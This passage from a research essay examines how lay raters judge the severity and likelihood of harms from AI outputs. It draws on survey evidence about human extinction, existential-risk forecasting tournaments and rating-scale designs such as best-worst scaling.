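| Zebra deaths | 44% | 35% |
| Human sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Human deaths, reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Human deaths, excellent long-term future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the basic version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample.

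The low figures in the top row don't show scope insensitivity. Someone who counted every death equally would also judge losing the first 80% of people to be worse than losing the last 20%, because it is four times as many deaths. The participants mostly left out the future that extinction would prevent.

### A mistake or a different moral view

The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that many participants had made a mistake. It contained almost no new information, since anyone can work out that extinction would leave humanity with no future. Yet in Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 27 percentage points higher among people who read the reminder. In both countries, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

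Other research suggests that people do care about what the basic question led them to overlook. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the pain of those who died, the loss of all human progress, and a duty to protect future generations. Someone who holds these values but considers only the immediate deaths is, by their own standards, leaving out part of the harm.

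But half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad even after the reminder. They may believe that death is bad because of what it does to the person who dies, and that never being born harms nobody. On that view, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity does most of the harm that extinction would do. This is a serious position in ethics, and people can hold it without making an error in arithmetic.

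People can also change their answer when the future is excellent without being inconsistent. In another survey by Schubert and colleagues, people expected the future to be about as good as the present. They could reasonably think losing that future would be bad, but losing a world without war or depression would be much worse.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change how highly people prioritised preventing extinction. Before answering questions about extinction, some participants considered the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the probability of extinction at which they said preventing it should be society's top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed their choices between reducing the risk of extinction and improving services such as healthcare. A short course on multiplying an outcome's likelihood by its size did not change these priorities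 either.

These results fit the idea that people have settled moral views, such as putting those who are suffering now ahead of future generations. But people can hold settled views they have never thought through. Spending priorities also depend on more than severity. Someone may think extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still prefer to fund hospitals because they doubt the money would prevent extinction.

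A sizeable minority had therefore overlooked something they would have counted if reminded, but those who still disagreed after the reminder weren't necessarily wrong. A developer who asks about outputs that could threaten humanity's survival should decide whether the loss of future generations counts as part of the harm, and tell raters. Otherwise, if two raters both expect everyone to die, one may count that loss and the other may not.

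Expert raters would not settle whether extinction is uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues put the basic version of the question to 28 people who considered reducing extinction risk their most important cause, and 24 found extinction uniquely bad. But the researchers had recruited them because of that commitment, so their answers reflect their values more than the accuracy of experts.

### How these errors could affect ratings of AI outputs

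There seems to be no published experiment in which lay raters judge the severity of harm from AI outputs that differ only in how many people they would harm, so applying this research to AI ratings is an inference.

The nearest test is Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, which asked participants to rate how well a simulated AI had detected people near railway tracks. The number of people present affected the ratings, but their position relative to the tracks mattered most. Participants penalised the AI for missing people in danger, although they had watched a video explaining that it could not assess danger. Raters may therefore think about consequences even when researchers ask about something else. However, participants were rating the AI's performance, not the severity of harm, and the number of people near a track is not the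 number who would be harmed.

If raters of AI outputs respond to deaths as people did in the war experiments, their scores could mislead a developer even when the raters rank the harms correctly. Suppose one model gives a single reply that would kill 1,000 people, and another gives ten replies that would each kill one person. The first model's reply would kill 100 times as many people as the second model's replies combined, but with a $\beta$ of 0.32 it would score only about nine times as high as a reply that would kill one person. The second model's ten replies would together score ten times as high as one such reply, so a developer who added up the scores would conclude that the second model was slightly worse.

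Raters could also put two harms in the wrong order if one victim is easier to picture. Suppose one reply would help a man poison his brother, who would lose a kidney. Another would help a factory hide a leak that would make 200 people in a nearby town lose a kidney each. A rater who imagines the brother in hospital might give the first reply a 4 and the second a 3. The man's cruelty might add to the difference. *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies* reports an experiment in which 1,105 people responded strongly to the intentions behind a policy but only weakly to large numerical differences in how well it worked.

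Some evidence suggests that reversals are uncommon. In Jiang and colleagues' survey of Facebook users, most of the six kinds of content rated most severe in every country were mass-scale harms such as terrorism. Lay raters may well recognise the worst broad categories but still have trouble telling which of two outputs is worse when both threaten many people.

Scale compression can add to the problem. Two recent scales put very unequal numbers of deaths at the same or neighbouring levels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset for training safer language models, has three levels of harm, and *MME-Safety* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, has a scale from 0 to 10:

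| Deaths | Perceived size if $\beta$ is 0.32 | Level in *PKU-SafeRLHF* | Score in *MME-Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Moderate | 7–10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | Severe | 7–10 |
| 1,000,000 | 83 | Severe | 7–10 |

An AI model assigned the scores in *MME-Safety*, but a lay rater would face the same limit on how high a score can go. On a five-point scale, someone who gives a vicious insult a 3 has only one higher score for a reply that would help kill thousands. Adding points to the scale reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On the 100-point scale that Li and colleagues used, a rater who gives a murder 90 has only ten points left for everything worse.

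Severity scales can include more levels for very large harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, put 1 to 99 deaths at the third of five levels, leaving two levels for larger disasters.

### Finding the cause of an underrated harm

When raters score a catastrophe too low, they may not have pictured the consequences, they may not have weighed them in proportion to their size, or the scale may not have gone any higher. A developer can tell these causes apart by also asking raters to estimate the number of deaths and to rate severity on a scale with no upper limit.

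Suppose one reply would kill 3 people and another would kill 30,000. Three imaginary raters give both replies a 4, the top score. On the scale with no upper limit, the reply that would kill 3 people is fixed at 10:

| Rater | Estimated deaths from the two replies | Scores from 0 to 4 | Ratings with no upper limit | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 10 and 20 | Doesn't picture the consequence |
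| Ben | 3 and 30,000 | 4 and 4 | 10 and 50 | Doesn't weigh it in proportion |
| Chloe | 3 and 30,000 | 4 and 4 | 10 and 100,000 | Has no higher point on the scale |

Ana's ratings match her estimates, but she hasn't realised how far the harm would spread. The participants who ignored humanity's future in the basic extinction question also overlooked part of the harm, although they knew how many people would die. Ana needs to know what would happen, so a longer scale would not help her.

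Ben knows the numbers, but his rating barely reflects them. One common explanation is that people judge by feeling. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes emotion as an on/off system that responds to images and stories but hardly to numbers. However, the evidence that stronger feelings make people less sensitive to size is weak. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* page, which tracks replications of a well-known 2004 study of this idea, lists one replication, with mixed results and a very small effect. Whatever the reason, it may help Ben to see the two replies side by side, as the officials did. If he still gives the same ratings and can explain why, they may reflect a difference in values.

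Chloe judged both replies correctly, and her ratings fail to show it only because the scale stops at 4. She needs a scale with higher scores, but that would not help Ana and might not help Ben.

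## How lay raters judge very small probabilities

Ana, Ben and Chloe were judging replies that were certain to kill, which real outputs almost never are. A chatbot's explanation of how a virus spreads might conceivably contribute to a million deaths, but the chance is tiny, and nobody knows how tiny. A rater who is asked only about severity should ignore that chance, but it seems to affect the answer anyway, and people are bad at judging chances that small.

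### How likelihood gets into severity ratings

When people are asked how bad something would be, they may answer a related question instead, such as how much it worries them. Their worry depends partly on whether they expect it to happen.

A German study shows the problem. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the public. (They give 1,110 in their abstract and 1,100 in their results.) Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how much risk it posed to them personally, and whether it would be positive or negative "assuming this development comes true". The researchers rescaled the six-point answers to run from −100 to +100:

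| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood (experts / public) | Risk (experts / public) | Value if it happens (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 / −19.8 | 30.7 / 42.3 | −80.8 / −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 / 18.1 | 43.9 / 57.2 | −50.8 / −45.8 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 / 25.9 | 17.6 / 39.8 | −47.9 / −43.5 |
| can recreate itself | 12.0 / 21.2 | 60.0 / 51.8 | −30.7 / −33.9 |

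Both groups rated the destruction of humanity a lower risk than the loss of control over AI, although it seems at least as bad. The simplest explanation is that they thought it was less likely. Rating it lower for that reason isn't a mistake, because "risk" can reasonably include likelihood.

The last column is more troubling, because that question told people to assume the development had happened. The experts rated the destruction of humanity much worse than loneliness. The public rated the two almost exactly the same. Few people can really believe that, so some participants may have let their disbelief soften the answer. Others may have been rushing, since the typical participant gave 75 ratings and answered the other questions in under ten minutes. The data can't separate these explanations, but they do show that telling people to assume an outcome doesn't guarantee a pure rating of its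 severity. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity. Their own averages show the reverse.)

Specialists have trouble with this too, as the nearly identical severity and likelihood scores from Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists suggest.

### Ignoring small risks or treating them as large

Raters often can't tell a small chance from a minuscule one, which matters if likelihood is going to influence the rating. Probability neglect is the tendency to react to an outcome with little regard for how probable it is. A rater who pictures a mass poisoning may be about as alarmed by a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of it as by a 1 in 100 chance. Another may decide that it won't happen and stop thinking about it.

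*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an article by a risk communication specialist, links the two reactions to outrage. Outraged people focus on how bad the outcome would be and exaggerate the risk, while others focus on the low probability and dismiss it. This is a practitioner's observation, not an experimental result, but it fits the League of Women Voters' alarm about nuclear power.

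People also overestimate small quantities they have no reason to fear. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reproduces data from a YouGov poll in which people estimated what share of the population belonged to various groups. The true share with a household income over $1 million rounds to 0%, but the average estimate was 20% and the median was 10%. For transgender people, the true share was about 1%, the average estimate 21% and the median 12%. Fear can't explain the income estimates. A possible explanation is that people who don't know a number hedge towards the middle of the scale, and when the true value is near 0%, nearly all the room for error is above it. Lichtenstein's participants similarly overestimated rare causes of death.

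Percentages may also mean something different to people who rarely use small ones. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and put the probability at about 15%. She seems to have meant "probably not". An analyst who multiplied her answer by the world's population would get over a billion expected deaths.

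Averaging raters' estimates doesn't fix errors in judging very small probabilities. Suppose a reply has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to a million deaths, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths. Out of 100 raters, 50 treat the chance as zero and 50 estimate it at 2%. Their mean estimate is 1%, which implies 10,000 expected deaths, or 100,000 times the correct figure. The median is also unreliable, because it would be either 0 or 2% if a single rater switched answers.

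### One group of people, two very different answers

A survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides striking evidence of how lay people judge tiny probabilities. In the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They were 89 experts, mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the results.

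The researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. The graduates' median initial estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then surveyed the same group again with a different form. It began with ten examples of events and their probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that a person is killed by lightning in their lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Participants then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

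| Group | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, first survey | 5% | 2% |
| Public, with examples and "1 in X" | 0.0000067% | 0.0000033% |

The first answer about extinction from any cause was larger by a factor of

$$\frac{0.05}{1/15{,}000{,}000} = 750{,}000$$

and the first answer about AI was 600,000 times as large as the second. Yet the relative sizes of the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which risk was larger and by roughly how much, but almost no idea of the absolute size of either.

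### Why the answers fell

The second form differed from the first in at least two ways, showing people examples of rare events and replacing percentages with odds. The examples may have worked as anchors, and may also have shown people how small a probability can be. The odds may have had a separate effect, because people rarely use percentages with five zeros after the decimal point, but "1 in 10 million" is a familiar way to describe the chance of winning a lottery. Participants were also answering for a second time, and may have guessed that the researchers wanted a different answer. Nobody can say how much each change contributed without a group that saw the examples with percentages and another that saw the odds without examples.

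There is some evidence for anchoring. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the researchers later repeated the exercise without the lowest probabilities on the list, and several participants chose the lowest remaining number. They may have treated the list as a rating scale and chosen the lowest option to mean "as unlikely as anything you've mentioned", whatever number was attached to it.

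Format also seems to matter. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more threatening than a risk of 5%. Raters answering in odds might therefore choose a lower probability to express the same level of worry. But that research concerns how people react to probabilities they are shown, not how they produce them, and the effect would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 750,000.

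### Neither answer is shown to be right

People gave the second answer after seeing real probabilities, such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Those odds provide no information about the odds of extinction, so the second answer isn't necessarily more accurate than the first.

The second answer, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, also has odd implications. If the yearly risk stayed constant, humanity's expected future would be more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. With a 5% chance over the same 78 years, it would be about 1,500 years. Very few participants can have worked this out, and they seem unlikely to have defended either figure if they had.

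The survey does prove that the group's median was wrong by a factor of at least 866 on one form or the other, whatever the true chance was. If the true chance was about 1 in 17,000, the first median was 866 times too high and the second was 866 times too low. Any other true value would make one of these errors bigger.

*Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate online survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for the chance of extinction within 100 years. This agreement is good evidence that such surveys are repeatable, but it doesn't support the figure itself, because the 912 graduates could also have repeated their 5% if the form had stayed the same.

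### Superforecasters and experts

The median expert in the tournament gave human extinction by 2100 six times the probability that the median superforecaster did, and extinction caused by AI about eight times the probability. The two groups were closer on catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years, with medians of 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters.

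Months of argument did little to close these gaps. The experts lowered their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group still put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Their estimates were closer, at 40% and 30%, for a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including the population falling by half. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when a disaster would happen.

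The difference between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the factor of 750,000. Both groups might resist such effects better than the public, because many of them had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But as of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the second form on them. The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored their answers, since it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

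A different set of experts might also have given quite different answers. About 42% of the experts who took part had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

On this evidence, a developer who uses expert probabilities as the reference standard would call the public's 5% estimate accurate, while one who uses superforecasters' probabilities would call it five times too high.

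### Whether the public is always more worried

In Brauner and colleagues' study, the public gave AI a mean risk rating of 34.7, compared with the experts' 19.3, and saw fewer benefits than the experts did. These overall averages fit the common assumption that the public exaggerates the dangers of technology and experts play them down.

Some statements don't fit this pattern. The experts saw more risk than the public in AI that can recreate itself, and in AI that writes scientific articles independently (42.0 and 33.6). On average, the experts also rated the developments as more likely than the public did, though the public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a small gap on a single statement is weak evidence of a real difference. The two groups broadly agreed on which developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73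 between their average likelihood ratings for the 71 statements.

In the tournament, the public was less worried about extinction than the experts but more worried than the superforecasters. Most of the German study's experts were academics who work on AI, while the tournament's experts were chosen for their knowledge of threats to humanity. This difference in experts could be enough to reverse the gap between them and the public, even if the public's views were the same in both studies.

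People who had come to hear about extinction gave far higher estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 50% to 70%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

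The gap is at least tenfold, but it is weak evidence about lay people in general. The audience had chosen to attend, and the researchers' question in 2023 did not include the assumption about companies. Expertise also does not fully explain the gap, because before the talk, attendees who knew the subject well gave estimates similar to those of newcomers.

The rise after the talk was also smaller than it looks from the medians. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers were the most likely to change theirs. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. Some people may also have felt pressure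 to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

The lowest range on the form was "under 5%", and a form like this can't show whether a respondent believes a probability is very small. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1 in 25, and the researchers would have counted both as 2.5%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi survey of 272 experts, has a similar difficulty. The experts considered 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025, and saw one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

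The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safety measures, they put every risk above 5%.

Those figures are far higher than the tournament's, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030. Much of the difference must come from the definition, since a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, and financial losses of any size didn't count. The format may also have contributed. An expert who gives a catastrophe one point out of 100 assigns it a 1% chance, and would have to give it a ten-thousandth of a point to express 1 in a million. The published figures are also means, so if nine experts give a catastrophe no points and the tenth gives it 50, the result is 5%. The study's organisers describe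 the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned.

The Delphi study had no public sample, so it can't show whether lay people worry more or less than these experts. The experts' probabilities for AI catastrophes were sometimes high enough that a lay answer of 5% would be low by comparison.

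People who expect faster AI progress aren't always more worried about its risks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey about when AI will beat superforecasters' 2024 level of accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The superforecasters expected this milestone soonest, even though they were the least worried group in the tournament.

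Lay estimates are therefore not consistently higher or lower than expert estimates. The direction of the gap depends on the choice of experts, the topic and how the question is asked, so a developer can't correct lay estimates by dividing them all by the same number.

### How accurate the experts have been

Experts' probabilities would be a better standard if experts had a good record. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had clearly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

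| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated the progress of climate technology. For instance, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

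Members of the public scored, on average, 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is about the third percentile. This is the best evidence in the tournament that lay people are worse at forecasting, because it compares their forecasts with what happened rather than with someone else's opinion.

It is weaker evidence about very small probabilities. The individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who guesses low scores well on such questions, but the scores barely distinguish one low guess from another. One common scoring method squares the forecast's error. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times lower, scores almost exactly zero. That difference is trivial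 compared with the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score.

Accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to how worried people were about extinction, so it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

Underestimating AI progress weakens any low estimate of the danger that relied on slow progress. In the tournament, superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled when they assumed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070. Still, the forecasters may not have underestimated the danger, since rapid progress could be safe. Forecasters also don't always miss by so much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were close for most of the tests it examined, although forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 percentage points.

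### Which errors can be tested

It is easy to test whether lay people misjudge small probabilities when the event is rare for any one person but happens often enough to count. Official records show, for example, roughly how many Americans die from bee stings each year. Karger described an experiment, led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, that uses such events to compare ways of asking people about small probabilities. After a few hundred participants, some ways were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that the pattern might not hold.

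A developer could also catch contradictions, as the two extinction surveys did, by asking the same raters about the same outputs in two formats. If the answers differ a thousandfold, the raters can't be well calibrated in both formats, whatever the true probabilities are.

For AI outputs, the most useful tests would ask raters to judge steps on the way to a harm. If raters give each of 1,000 replies a 1% chance of helping a novice complete a safe laboratory task, and their estimates are accurate, about ten of the replies should help. Such a test could check estimates down to perhaps 1 in several hundred, but not whether raters can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million. The probabilities of catastrophe that matter to developers may well be in that range.

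No one can yet test the claim that the public overestimates the chance of extinction from AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good substitutes for the outcome are hard to find. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with a risk of either 5% or 1 in 15 million.

Comparing lay people with experts shows only that they disagree, and a very low expert figure deserves particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Allowing for the chance that it isn't gives

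$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound. Suppose a virologist calculates that a chatbot's reply has a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a pandemic. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10 million, roughly 100 times the virologist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A lay rater who wrote down 1 in 10 million would appear to have exaggerated the danger a hundredfold, and would be right.

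## Designing the question and the scale

Some errors in lay ratings come from the form rather than the rater. For example, the same college graduates gave very different chances of extinction on two forms. Changing a form takes little effort, but researchers have tested few such changes on AI outputs.

### Splitting the question

To say how harmful a reply is, a rater has to settle several things at once. A developer can ask about them one at a time:

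1. What is the main harm this reply could lead to?
2. How many people would it affect?
3. How far would they recover, and how soon?
4. How likely is the harm if the chatbot gives this reply?
5. How likely is it if the chatbot refuses?

The first three answers describe severity, the fourth gives the likelihood of harm with the reply, and the fifth gives the likelihood without it. The reply adds the difference between the last two. For example, the workable instructions for poisoning a canteen had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 days of illness. If the chance would be 1 in 1,250 without them, because the poisoner might find a recipe online, the reply adds only a 1 in 5,000 chance, so the expected harm it adds is 2 days of illness rather than 10. Many lay raters won't know enough to answer the last two questions, but a wrong answer there won't affect the first three.

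*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that splits harm in a similar way. An AI model lists who might be affected if a chatbot complied with a request, and how. It also labels the likelihood, extent and immediacy of each effect. The program multiplies the weights for these labels, adds up the results and classifies the request as safe or unsafe. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced existing labels on 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests.

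A developer can collect separate answers and then lose information by combining them badly. Here, the learned weights were near zero for effects with a low likelihood and the same for "significant", "substantial" and "major" effects, so a small chance of a mass poisoning would barely change the result. The yes-or-no labels may be the reason, since they didn't distinguish a bad request from a much worse one. The program lets a developer set the weights by hand instead.

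In a separate check, 126 online workers broadly agreed with the AI model's lists and labels. But agreeing with an answer is easier than producing one, so this doesn't show that lay raters could fill in the lists themselves. Other studies, such as the *Farsight* evaluation, have asked human raters separate questions about AI outputs, but they didn't ask a second group one overall question about the same outputs. It is therefore still unknown whether splitting the question makes lay ratings more accurate.

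A developer can also split the question by kind of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels for each, from negligible to catastrophic. An AI program assigns the levels, and MIT reports that its ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. With separate ratings, a rater doesn't have to weigh a false belief against a broken leg, but someone still has to do so to decide which incident deserves attention first.

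### Labelled points and open numbers

Most studies of AI outputs use scales with a few labelled points, which are quick to explain and answer, but people don't use them consistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked online workers to rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. Workers saw 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. In 37% of these cases, workers gave a different answer the second time, and the average change was 1.27 points.

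Labelled points are also the usual cause of scale compression. The top point may be too low for the most severe harms, as it was for Chloe. Or the scale may have separate points for two very unequal harms but not show how far apart they are, so an analyst treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 0 to 1.

Open-ended numbers, such as an estimate of deaths or a score with no upper limit, solve the first problem, but the answers can be hard to compare, as they were when a survey asked Facebook users to set fines for harmful posts. Such numbers seem to be untested as a measure of the severity of harms from AI outputs.

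### Turning comparisons into a scale

In a paired comparison, a rater sees two outputs and picks the more harmful one. This removes the problem of strict and lenient raters, because raters don't have to decide what each point on a rating scale means.

Analysts convert the choices into scores by assuming that the further apart two outputs are in severity, the more often people will pick the worse one. A common version, called a probit model, is

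$$P(\text{A judged worse than B}) = \Phi(s_A - s_B)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two severity scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If 69% of raters say A is worse than B, the gap between them is about 0.5. If 84% say B is worse than C, that gap is about 1. The model then puts A 1.5 above C, and predicts that 93% of people would call A worse than C. The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way with a slightly different curve.

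Paired comparison estimates the distance between two harms entirely from how much raters disagree about which is worse. Suppose all raters agree that a reply that would kill ten people is worse than one that would kill one person, and that a reply that would kill a million is worse than one that would kill ten. Both comparisons come out at 100%, so the results don't show that the second gap is far larger than the first. Paired comparison can therefore rank harms, but it can't measure their sizes without extra information.

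Pairwise comparison requires many judgments. A set of 1,000 outputs contains 499,500 pairs. Raters don't need to judge every pair, but they need to judge enough to link every output to the rest.

Best-worst choice is more efficient than comparing outputs two at a time. The rater sees a small set of outputs, usually four, and picks the most and least severe. If the rater picks A as the most severe of A, B, C and D, and D as the least, this settles five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. For 1,000 outputs, a developer might use 1,500 to 2,000 such sets. An output's score is usually the share of times raters picked it as the most severe minus the share of times they picked it as the least severe. If an output appears in eight sets and is picked as the most severe in five and the least severe in one, it scores 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5.

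Best-worst scores also suffer from scale compression. Suppose a collection of 1,000 replies contains one recipe for a nerve agent, one for a pipe bomb and 998 insults. Raters will pick each recipe as the most severe reply in its set, unless both recipes are in the same set. Both will score 1 or close to it, however many people each could kill. The rudest reply in a collection of mild insults would also score about 1.

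### Best-worst choice compared with rating scales

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the most direct test of the two methods. Online workers judged 3,207 words and phrases on the nine-point scale and, separately, by best-worst choice in sets of four. The researchers collected the same number of answers for each method, then repeatedly split the answers in half at random and compared the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for the rating scale.

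The difference was much larger for phrases that are harder to judge. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. This is encouraging for rating AI outputs, which are more complicated than single words.

Best-worst choice also reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many answers as the rating scale needed. But each answer covered four terms, so workers had to read about 12 terms for every 10 they would have read with the rating scale. The extra reading hardly matters when the terms are single words, but with 500-word chatbot replies, best-worst choice no longer saves raters any work.

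*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used best-worst choice to score how offensive 6,000 Reddit comments were. Online workers, 725 in all, made 95,255 judgments of sets of four comments, and scores from two random halves of these judgments had a correlation of 0.88. The researchers expected comparisons to reduce desensitisation. After reading many vile comments, someone may rate a moderately offensive one as harmless, but they can still tell that it is worse than a polite one. Comparisons could therefore be useful for people who rate harmful AI outputs all day.

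The correlation shows that the scores are repeatable. The study had no rating-scale group, so it can't show whether they are better than scores from a rating scale. The researchers also answered about 5% of the questions themselves and discarded all the work of anyone who agreed with them on fewer than 70% of those questions. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove people who disagree with the researchers about what is offensive.

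*Annotating Hate Speech* (Poletto, Basile and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods of collecting judgments. Online workers judged 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma using a yes-or-no question, a five-point scale and best-worst choice. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each set of labels and measured how well it predicted the labels of tweets it hadn't seen. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and range from 0 to 1, were 0.644 for best-worst choice, 0.627 for yes or no and 0.594 for the five-point scale.

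Poletto and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that best-worst choice produces better training material. The method's best result came from a cutoff that counted over 40% of the tweets as hateful, compared with 16% for the yes-or-no question, and a classifier learns a category more easily when it has more examples. With a cutoff that made the shares roughly equal, best-worst choice scored only 0.601. The researchers also tested each classifier on labels from the same method, so a high score means the labels are predictable but doesn't show that they are right. Best-worst choice also cost the most money and took the most time.

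The methods also sometimes produce different scores for the same item. *Comparison of two annotation schemes to derive offensiveness scores in HurtLex* (Tontodimamma, Anzani and Fontanella, 2022) scored a list of hateful words with both a five-point scale and best-worst choice, and examined the words that received opposite scores.

Asking raters to compare texts in pairs does not settle close calls. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), four people compared 60 pairs of texts, choosing the one in each pair that expressed more fear about immigration, and their agreement was modest. The test was hard because the study deliberately used pairs on which two scoring methods disagreed. A developer who needs to rank 50 similar replies about household chemicals would face a similar difficulty.

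### Comparisons of AI outputs

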